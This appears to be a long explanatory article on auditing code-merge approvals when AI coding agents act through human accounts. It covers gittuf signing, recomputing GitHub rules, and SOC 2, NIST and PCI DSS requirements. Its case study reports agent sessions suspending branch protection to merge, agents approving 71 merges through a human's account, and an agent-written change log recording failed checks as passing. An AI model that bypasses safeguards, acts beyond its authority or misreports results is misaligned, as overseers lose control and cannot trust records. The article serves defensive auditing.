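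gittuf allows one person to have separate keys for separate roles. Alice could use an ordinary key for her own branches and a hardware key for main. The rule for main would list only the hardware key, and she would set it to require a touch for each signature. An agent on her laptop could then still push to her branches, but it could not authorise a merge without her.

Some signing services rely on accounts to avoid managing keys. GitHub's *Introducing Artifact Attestations* (2024) explains that its attestations for finished software place trust in "the security of your GitHub account". This can be a sensible way to trace where a program came from, but it doesn't solve the problem of shared accounts.

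If an agent gets hold of a key, revoking the key protects only later changes. gittuf still accepts earlier signatures, because the key was valid at the time. The shop has to review every change that the key authorised and mark the bad log entries as skipped.

### Verifying before deployment

The shop's deployment system could check the refund change like this:

1. Load the root keys from its own storage, not from the repository.
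2. Fetch the latest log, rules and approvals, and confirm that the log extends the copy saved at the last deployment.
3. Run gittuf's `verify-ref` command on main.
4. Confirm that the commit it is about to install is the one that passed.
5. Stop the deployment if any step fails.

Step 3 is necessary because gittuf does not automatically verify new entries from the host, even though its design calls for this. The `verify-ref` command has checked the full history by default since an early release, according to gittuf's *Releases*. A separate command, `verify-mergeable`, can test a change before the merge. The instructions for these checks must be stored where no coding agent can edit them.

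Versions of gittuf before 0.14.0 have a flaw, described in *CVE-2026-44544 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Anyone who could push to the log could bring back an old policy, as long as it was still trusted under the current root keys. An agent could have used this to restore a policy that listed its own key. After upgrading, an administrator must also run a command that adds a version number to the policy, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38414*.

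Commercial products offer a similar check that depends more on the host. The software company JFrog records signed evidence when a pull request merges, and attaches it when a team promotes a version of its application towards release, according to JFrog's *GitHub Integration for PR Merge Evidence*. The evidence includes who approved and merged the change, stale approvals, and commits with no attestation, according to JFrog's *View GitHub PR Merge Evidence*, so it can reveal that c2 lacks an approval.

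### Auditing signed approvals

An auditor can repeat the verification on a separate computer, after confirming the root keys with the people who hold them. The auditor should compare the host's log with an engineer's copy and note the first revision that gittuf covers, because gittuf treats everything earlier as valid. A merge by someone who does not use gittuf will have no log entry of its own, so the auditor should look for these merges in the main branch's history. The auditor should then list every skipped entry and every change to the rules.

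For each key that could authorise a change to main, the auditor then needs to know who held it, on which device, and whether any agent could have used it. No command can answer this, so the shop should keep a dated list of these details and have each key holder confirm it. If Alice's key was in a file on a laptop where an agent ran in March, the auditor should treat her March signatures as unproven, even though they all pass verification.

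### Adoption so far

gittuf is still an unusual choice. OpenSSF promoted it from its "sandbox" stage to "incubating" in June 2025, according to OpenSSF's *From Sandbox to Incubating* (2025). Some open-source projects use it, including gittuf itself, and the financial data company Bloomberg has been running a pilot. The published evaluations do not report how many repositories depend on it or how often it has caught an unapproved change.

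PureOS's *gittuf* describes version 0.9.0 as an alpha release and warns against using it as the main way to protect a repository. A team should check whether that warning still applies to the current version. Debian's *gittuf* lists version 0.15.0 in the testing edition of the Linux distribution, but the stable edition still has 0.9.0. Debian's *CVE-2026-44544* marks that older version as vulnerable to the policy rollback. For now, the shop should run gittuf alongside GitHub's approval rule. It should use gittuf to block deployments only after a trial in which its engineers have signed every merge.

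## Auditing past merges

Most teams have no signed approvals yet, so an auditor has to rely on the code host's ordinary records. The auditor can use the records of reviews and test runs to check whether each merge met the approval rule. This is safer than assuming that the host enforced the rule shown in its settings on every merge. That assumption would have been wrong at Bashi AI, because agents suspended the rule several times and it never covered some branches.

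### Recomputing the rule from records

Manji did this for the startup's merges. His test, which he calls the core gate property, requires an approval from an account other than the author's and a successful run of the required check. Both must come before the merge, and both must apply to the pull request's final head commit. For one pull request, the steps are:

1. Note the author, the merge time and the head commit. The head is the last commit in the pull request, not the new commit that a squash creates on main.
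2. List the approvals that other accounts submitted before the merge.
3. Remove any approval that GitHub marks as dismissed, and any that the same reviewer replaced with a later review before the merge.
4. Look for a remaining approval that names the head commit. Without one, the merge fails the test.
5. List every run of the required check on the head commit that started before the merge, including reruns. If there are none, the merge fails.
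6. Take the run that started last. If it did not succeed, or finished only after the merge, the merge fails.
7. Record the reason for each failure.

Manji describes the part of step 3 about later reviews but leaves it out of his pseudocode. A script that followed only the pseudocode would pass a merge even if Dana had approved c1 at 14:05 and requested changes to it at 14:06. The script should ignore later comments, though, because a comment on GitHub does not withdraw an approval.

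GitHub's API supplies the necessary fields, but each leaves something open:

| What the auditor needs to know | GitHub fields | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the change, and when | The review's `user`, `state` and `submitted_at` | Whether a person or an agent decided |
| Which code they approved | The review's `commit_id` and the pull request's `headRefOid` | Whether they considered the combined change, if it came from a stack |
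| Whether the tests passed first | The check run's `head_sha`, `started_at`, `completed_at` and `conclusion` | What the tests covered at that time |
| Who merged the change, and when | The pull request's `merged_by` and `merged_at` | On whose instruction the account acted |

Testing all 786 pull requests took about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a team could run the script every night. It should run where no agent can edit it. It also has to download every attempt of a check and every page of a list. By default, GitHub's API returns only the latest attempt, which could hide an earlier result, and only the first page. Chung and Hassan had to exclude 2,107 of Copilot's pull requests from their study, and the data for 1,334 of those stopped after 30 events. If the script cannot find a complete record, it should report that instead of a pass or a failure.

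The property covers only the core of an approval rule. For the refund limit, the online shop also needs to check that the approver belonged to the payments team on that day. If the agent has its own account, the script should also check that at least one approver was someone other than the person who requested the change.

### The refund change, recomputed

Suppose the auditor runs the test on several versions of what might have happened that Tuesday:

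| What happened | Approval | `tests` on the merged commit | Merge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 merges as Dana approved it | Dana's account, c1, 14:05 | Passed, 13:50 to 13:57 | c1, 14:07 | Pass |
| c2 merges on the approval of c1 | Dana's account, c1, 14:05 | Passed, 14:09 to 14:16 | c2, 14:10 | Fail: the approval names an earlier commit, and the check was still running |
| Dana approves c2 that evening | Dana's account, c2, 18:30 | Passed, 14:09 to 14:16 | c2, 14:10 | Fail: the approval and the test result both came too late |
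| An agent approves c2 through Dana's account | Dana's account, c2, 14:17 | Passed, 14:09 to 14:16 | c2, 14:18 | Pass |

GitHub should have blocked the merge at 14:10 under the shop's ruleset. Since it didn't, somebody must have weakened or bypassed the rule, or the rule didn't cover the branch. The auditor can look for the cause in the settings history. The successful test run at 14:16 does not excuse the merge, because nobody could have known the result six minutes earlier.

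In the last case, the $2,000 limit passes the test although no person approved it, because the records identify only the account.

### The results at Bashi AI

Bashi AI builds software that credit funds use to analyse borrowers' financial documents. It was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an independent accountant assesses a company's controls over matters such as security. The study covers every pull request the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji and two software engineers all used agents to work on the code.

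The results exclude 63 pull requests from a bot that updates outside packages:

| Period and destination | Merges | Prior approval of the merged head | Check passed before the merge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, into main, from 3 October | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, into other branches | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

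During the setup period, most changes passed their tests but had no approval from a second account. Another 22 changes had an approval, but it was for an earlier commit. These merges did not break the company's policy, because the policy was not yet final.

The result for main after 3 October is what we would expect if the rule worked, and the test did not rely on GitHub having enforced it. However, the enforced period lasted only two weeks, and for 71 of the 263 merges, the only approvals came from an agent using Manji's account.

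### How merges got past the rule

Checking the current settings would not have revealed that the protection had been suspended. On 25 September, an agent session extended the rule to administrators, and about an hour later another session removed that protection. The second session and its helpers merged nine pull requests before restoring the protection more than two hours later. From 30 September, during an emergency the company had recorded, scripts removed the protection before individual merges and restored it afterward.

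Manji found a settings change in the transcripts that explained each unapproved merge into a protected branch during the transition. The shop's auditor should try to do the same with the audit log. If no settings change explains an unapproved merge, code may be entering the branch by a route that nobody knows about.

Failed checks that a script recorded as passing need a different remedy. The company's change log also listed those four merges as passing, so an auditor who relied on it would have missed the failures. The recomputation found them by reading the named check on the exact commit. The company has since changed its merge script to read the check the same way, and the rule on main would now block such a merge regardless of the script.

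Even a genuine pass can mean different things on different dates. On 7 October, Bashi AI split its required check into several jobs but kept the old name, so an auditor needs a dated list of what the check contained.

The stack that an agent merged on 14 October shows why an auditor should check which branch each pull request merged into. Between 17:05 and 17:15, one engineer approved all eight pull requests in the stack, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. The agent then combined the upper seven by merging them into working branches that the rule did not cover. For six of them, the tests on the new head commits did not start until 8 to 11 minutes after the merge. All six passed, and the rule applied when the combined change of 1,325 lines in 56 files entered main. An auditor should trace the code to the merge into main and ask the engineer how closely they read the combined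 change.

Dismissed approvals can distort a simple count. Of the 106 approvals that GitHub dismissed at Bashi AI, 29 lapsed because somebody updated the branch from main, 26 because somebody added commits, and 51 because somebody rewrote the branch, which removed the approved commit from the pull request's history. All but one of the 84 affected pull requests received a new approval before they merged. The exception was a production release, which an approver accepted five hours after the merge.

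The dismissals mostly show that the rule worked, provided the auditor's export keeps each approval's state. GitHub dismissed no approvals on unprotected branches, so stale approvals there still look valid.

Written instructions were a weak control. The team wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents between 21 September and 8 October. Technical measures fully enforced three of them and partly enforced seven, while the other 35 existed only as text. When a team presents an instruction to its agents as a control, the auditor should ask what happens if an agent ignores it.

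### What the 71 approvals can show

Manji decided some of the 71 merges himself and had a session submit his decisions. He left others to sessions that he had told to review the code critically. Nobody can now tell which merges belong to which group, so they can't be counted as 71 proven cases in which no person decided.

From 28 September, Manji's account approved 86 pull requests that the bot had not opened, and the transcripts show that an agent session submitted each approval. In most cases, the session ran a script that approved a change only if all the checks on its head commit had passed. To test how well he had matched commands to GitHub's records, Manji checked 15 approvals and 15 merges by hand and found one error, in a merge.

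For 57 of the 71 merges, the change itself also carried an agent's label. GitHub shows one person's account proposing the code and another's approving it, though agents had worked on both the proposal and the approval. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 had reached production.

An engineer's account approved each of the other 192 merges, but that does not prove that a person made each decision. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers. The engineer who uses agents to draft reviews describes personally making the final decision. This is better evidence than Manji has for the approvals from his own account, but it is still self-reported.

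Manji's account is candid but not independent. He directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to describe and wrote the study with Claude's help. He also manages the two engineers he surveyed. The company's GitHub plan did not give him access to the organization's audit log through the API, so he reconstructed the history of the settings from the change log and the transcripts. Agents had helped write the change log, and the transcripts cannot show changes made on GitHub's website.

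He used those two sources only for dates and causes and took the test results from GitHub's own records, so the counts are more reliable than the explanations. No auditor has assessed any of the evidence. Manji suggests that an engineer rerun the script as a stronger check.

### Choosing the merges and sorting the failures

The shop's auditor should start with the history of main and of every other branch that the servers install code from. A list of pull requests would miss any code that somebody pushed directly. At Bashi AI, seven commits reached main that way, all in the first two days. The auditor should also note which changes went into each release. Manji expects a SOC 2 auditor to start from the five production releases and the changes they contained.

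The audit period needs a fixed start and end. If the organization says its rule has applied continuously since a certain date, the auditor should test every merge from that date on. The list of merges should also include bots' changes, with separate totals, because a different rule may apply to them.

After running the test, the auditor should sort the failures by what the policy required:

| Finding | Treatment |
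|---|---|
| Nobody approved the change | A breach; the code's owner reviews it now |
| The approval came after the merge | A breach, unless an emergency procedure allowed it and somebody declared the emergency before the merge |
| The approval names an earlier commit | A breach; the owner reviews everything added since |
| The check failed, was still running or had not started | A breach, even if a later run passed |
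| The policy did not cover the branch | No breach; the auditor follows the code to the branch where the rule applies |
| The record is incomplete | Unproven; the auditor looks for another copy |

In the transition period at Bashi AI, 17 of the 18 failures broke the policy, and the other was a merge into a working branch.

### Sampling and interviewing the approvers

The audit script can test every merge, so there is no reason to test only a sample. A small sample would probably miss a brief suspension of the approval rule. The script that set the required approvals to zero for ten seconds merged only one pull request. A random sample of 25 of the study's 723 merges would include that merge only about 3.5% of the time.

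An auditor cannot interview people about thousands of approvals, so sampling is useful for finding out who made the decisions. Here, the auditor has to ask the people whose names are on the approvals, because a larger sample of GitHub's records would not help. A random sample of 25 from the 263 enforced merges into main would contain about seven of the 71 approvals in question, and each would look normal in those records.

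The shop could ask about every high-tier approval and a random sample of the rest. If 60 randomly chosen approvals all turn out to be genuine, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the approvals in the group they were drawn from are false. The auditor can add approvals that look unusual, such as several within a few minutes or one given seconds after the tests finished, but should report those separately because including them would make the overall rate of false approvals look higher than it is.

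Someone other than the approver's manager should hold the interview, in person or through a channel that agents cannot use. The auditor could show Dana the exact diff of c1 and ask:

- Did you submit this approval yourself, or did an agent submit it for you?
- If an agent submitted it, had you already made the decision?
- What did you read, and what did you leave to agents or tests?
- Did you know who had asked for the change and whether an agent had written it?
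- Could any agent have used your login that day?
- Did you attach a condition, and did anyone meet it before the merge?

The answers may differ from what the team assumes. On a scale from 1 to 5, Manji's two engineers gave 3 and 4 for whether they had read and understood every changed line, and 2 and 3 for whether they knew that an agent had prepared a colleague's pull request. Both said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff. One had run a test five times on an agent's change and seen it fail three times, although the change had passed CI.

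In an interview, Dana may not remember the change, or may not want to admit that she let an agent approve it. If she doesn't remember, the auditor should count her approval as unproven. The auditor should also compare her answers with other evidence, such as a fresh login at the time of the approval.

Session transcripts can show whether an agent submitted the approval, but Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days. The shop should copy them to storage that agents cannot alter. It should also hold the interviews monthly, while people still remember, and ask approvers to note any decision they delegate.

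### Reporting each branch separately

A single pass rate for the whole repository can mislead. From 28 September, 93% of Bashi AI's merges met the test. Adding up Manji's figures by destination gives a more useful picture:

| Destination | Merges | Met the test | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 319 | 303 | 95% |
| Production | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Working branches | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| All | 332 | 308 | 93% |

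The failures on working branches were outside the policy, but the one on production was a release that reached customers without prior approval. The shop's report should state which branches its policy covers and list each failure on those branches with its cause.

The audit report should also show how many approvals in the interview sample the approvers confirmed, how many they denied and how many remain unproven. For the main branch at Bashi AI, the first part of the report would state that all 263 merges since 3 October met the test. The second part would state that an agent submitted the only valid approval for 71 of them and that nobody recorded who decided. If the organization uses an external review system, the report can include the merges that did not match that system's decisions.

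### What SOC 2 requires

For a SOC 2 report, auditors judge an organization against criteria from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Criterion CC8.1 in the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) requires the organization to authorize, test, approve and implement changes, among other steps. Its points of focus describe approval and testing before a change goes live, and a process for approving urgent changes. Neither the criterion nor these points call for a second person.

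In 2022 the AICPA revised the points of focus. The accounting firm Baker Tilly reports that the revision clarified those on change management, including segregation of duties (dividing a task so that no one person controls all of it). Wolf & Company interprets this in *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* to mean that nobody should be able to approve or test their own work. But the accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023) explains that the points of focus are considerations rather than criteria, and that the criteria did not change.

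A company can therefore choose how to meet CC8.1, but an auditor will probably expect a second person to be involved in each change, or a good explanation of why no one else was. In *Independent Code Review (systematically enforced segregation of duties)*, the audit firm Sensiba lists pull request approval as one option, along with enforced approval of releases, complete separation of developers from operations, and automatic alerts about changes.

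If a company tells its auditor that a second person approves every change, the auditor will test that claim. CC8.1 does not require approval by someone other than the author, but Bashi AI chose to offer it as a control, so the 71 merges matter.

### NIST's controls for two people

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a catalogue called *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Several of its controls call for dual authorization, which is approval by two people. Three of them are relevant to code changes and the records about them, and each applies only to the systems, actions or records that an organization selects:

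- CM-5(4) covers changes to selected parts of a system. Two qualified people have to approve and implement each change, according to the text in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*. They need the skill to judge whether it is correct, and both are accountable for it.
- AC-3(2) covers selected privileged commands and other actions. G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* adds that organizations should consider rotating the two roles to make collusion harder, and should weigh the risk of delay when an immediate response is necessary.
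- AU-9(5) covers moving or deleting selected audit records, according to Tenable's *Dual Authorization*.

These controls require a second person wherever an organization adopts them. An agent cannot fill either role under CM-5(4), because the wording refers to individuals who are accountable for the change. If an agent writes and merges the refund change and Dana approves it, Dana is only one of the two people required.

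The shop could apply CM-5(4) to its payments code, AC-3(2) to changes to the approval rule, and AU-9(5) to its stored logs. If Bashi AI had enforced AC-3(2) for changes to branch protection, an agent with Manji's login could not have suspended the rule alone.

NIST's catalogue also has more general controls for separation of duties and change management. GSA (2022), which buys technology and services for other US government agencies, links these controls to secure branching and merging in its guidance. An organization that follows NIST can therefore use the recomputed results as evidence even if it has not adopted dual authorization.

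### PCI DSS and the refund code

Companies that handle payment card data must follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024). It requires people or automated tools to review custom software before release. If people do the review, requirement 6.2.3.1 states that the reviewer must know how to review code securely and must not be the code's author, and that management must review and approve the change before release.

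A non-manager can give the management approval if the company has formally made them accountable for releases and they neither wrote nor reviewed the code. So if the refund code falls under PCI DSS and Dana is an ordinary engineer who reviews it by hand, her approval is not enough. The shop could have Dana review the code and Lee, as release manager, approve the release. A ticket that gates deployment would be a convenient place to record Lee's decision.

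The requirement does not define who the author is when an agent writes the code. The cautious answer is to treat Sam, who requested the change, as the author, so that he cannot fill either of the other two roles.

If a company relies entirely on automated review, the two conditions do not apply. But requirement 6.5.4 still calls for separate roles so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. This is partly to make fraud harder, since two people would have to collude to hide it. Small teams whose members have several roles can use other procedures to provide accountability. Before relying on review by an AI agent, a company should ask its assessor whether that counts as an automated process.

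PCI DSS also supports the audit procedure described here. Assessors trace recent changes back to their documentation, and where people review code by hand, assessors both interview staff and examine the evidence. The PCI Security Standards Council calls code review tiring and recommends keeping reviews small and paying attention to reviewers' workload. Bashi AI's approvers handled a median of 6.5 approvals on days when they approved anything, though that figure does not measure how long each approval took.

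### Guidance on agents in 2026

Auditors are only beginning to address agents. In 2026 the accounting firm KPMG announced that changes to the Trust Services Criteria were coming and would probably cover AI. Until they are published, CC8.1 applies to an agent's change just as it does to a person's.

KPMG also published guidance in 2026 on agents in financial reporting, warning that agents can undermine segregation of duties by combining steps that companies used to keep separate, and that shared service accounts can weaken the audit trail. Both happened at Bashi AI when agents shared Manji's account. The guidance is not about software and does not create a new requirement for code review.

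Manji proposes that a company use its SOC 2 system description, the part of the report where it explains how its systems and controls work, to disclose approvals submitted by agents. He also wants a record showing that a person with authority owned each decision. He plans to make that disclosure and give his agents their own identities before the audit, but they were still using his account three days after the study ended.

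Before the audit period begins, the online shop should agree with its auditor on what counts as a person's approval and what evidence will prove it. If the auditor rejects approvals that an agent submitted for Dana, she can start giving her approvals herself. If the shop found this out a year later, it would have a year of approvals that it could not prove.
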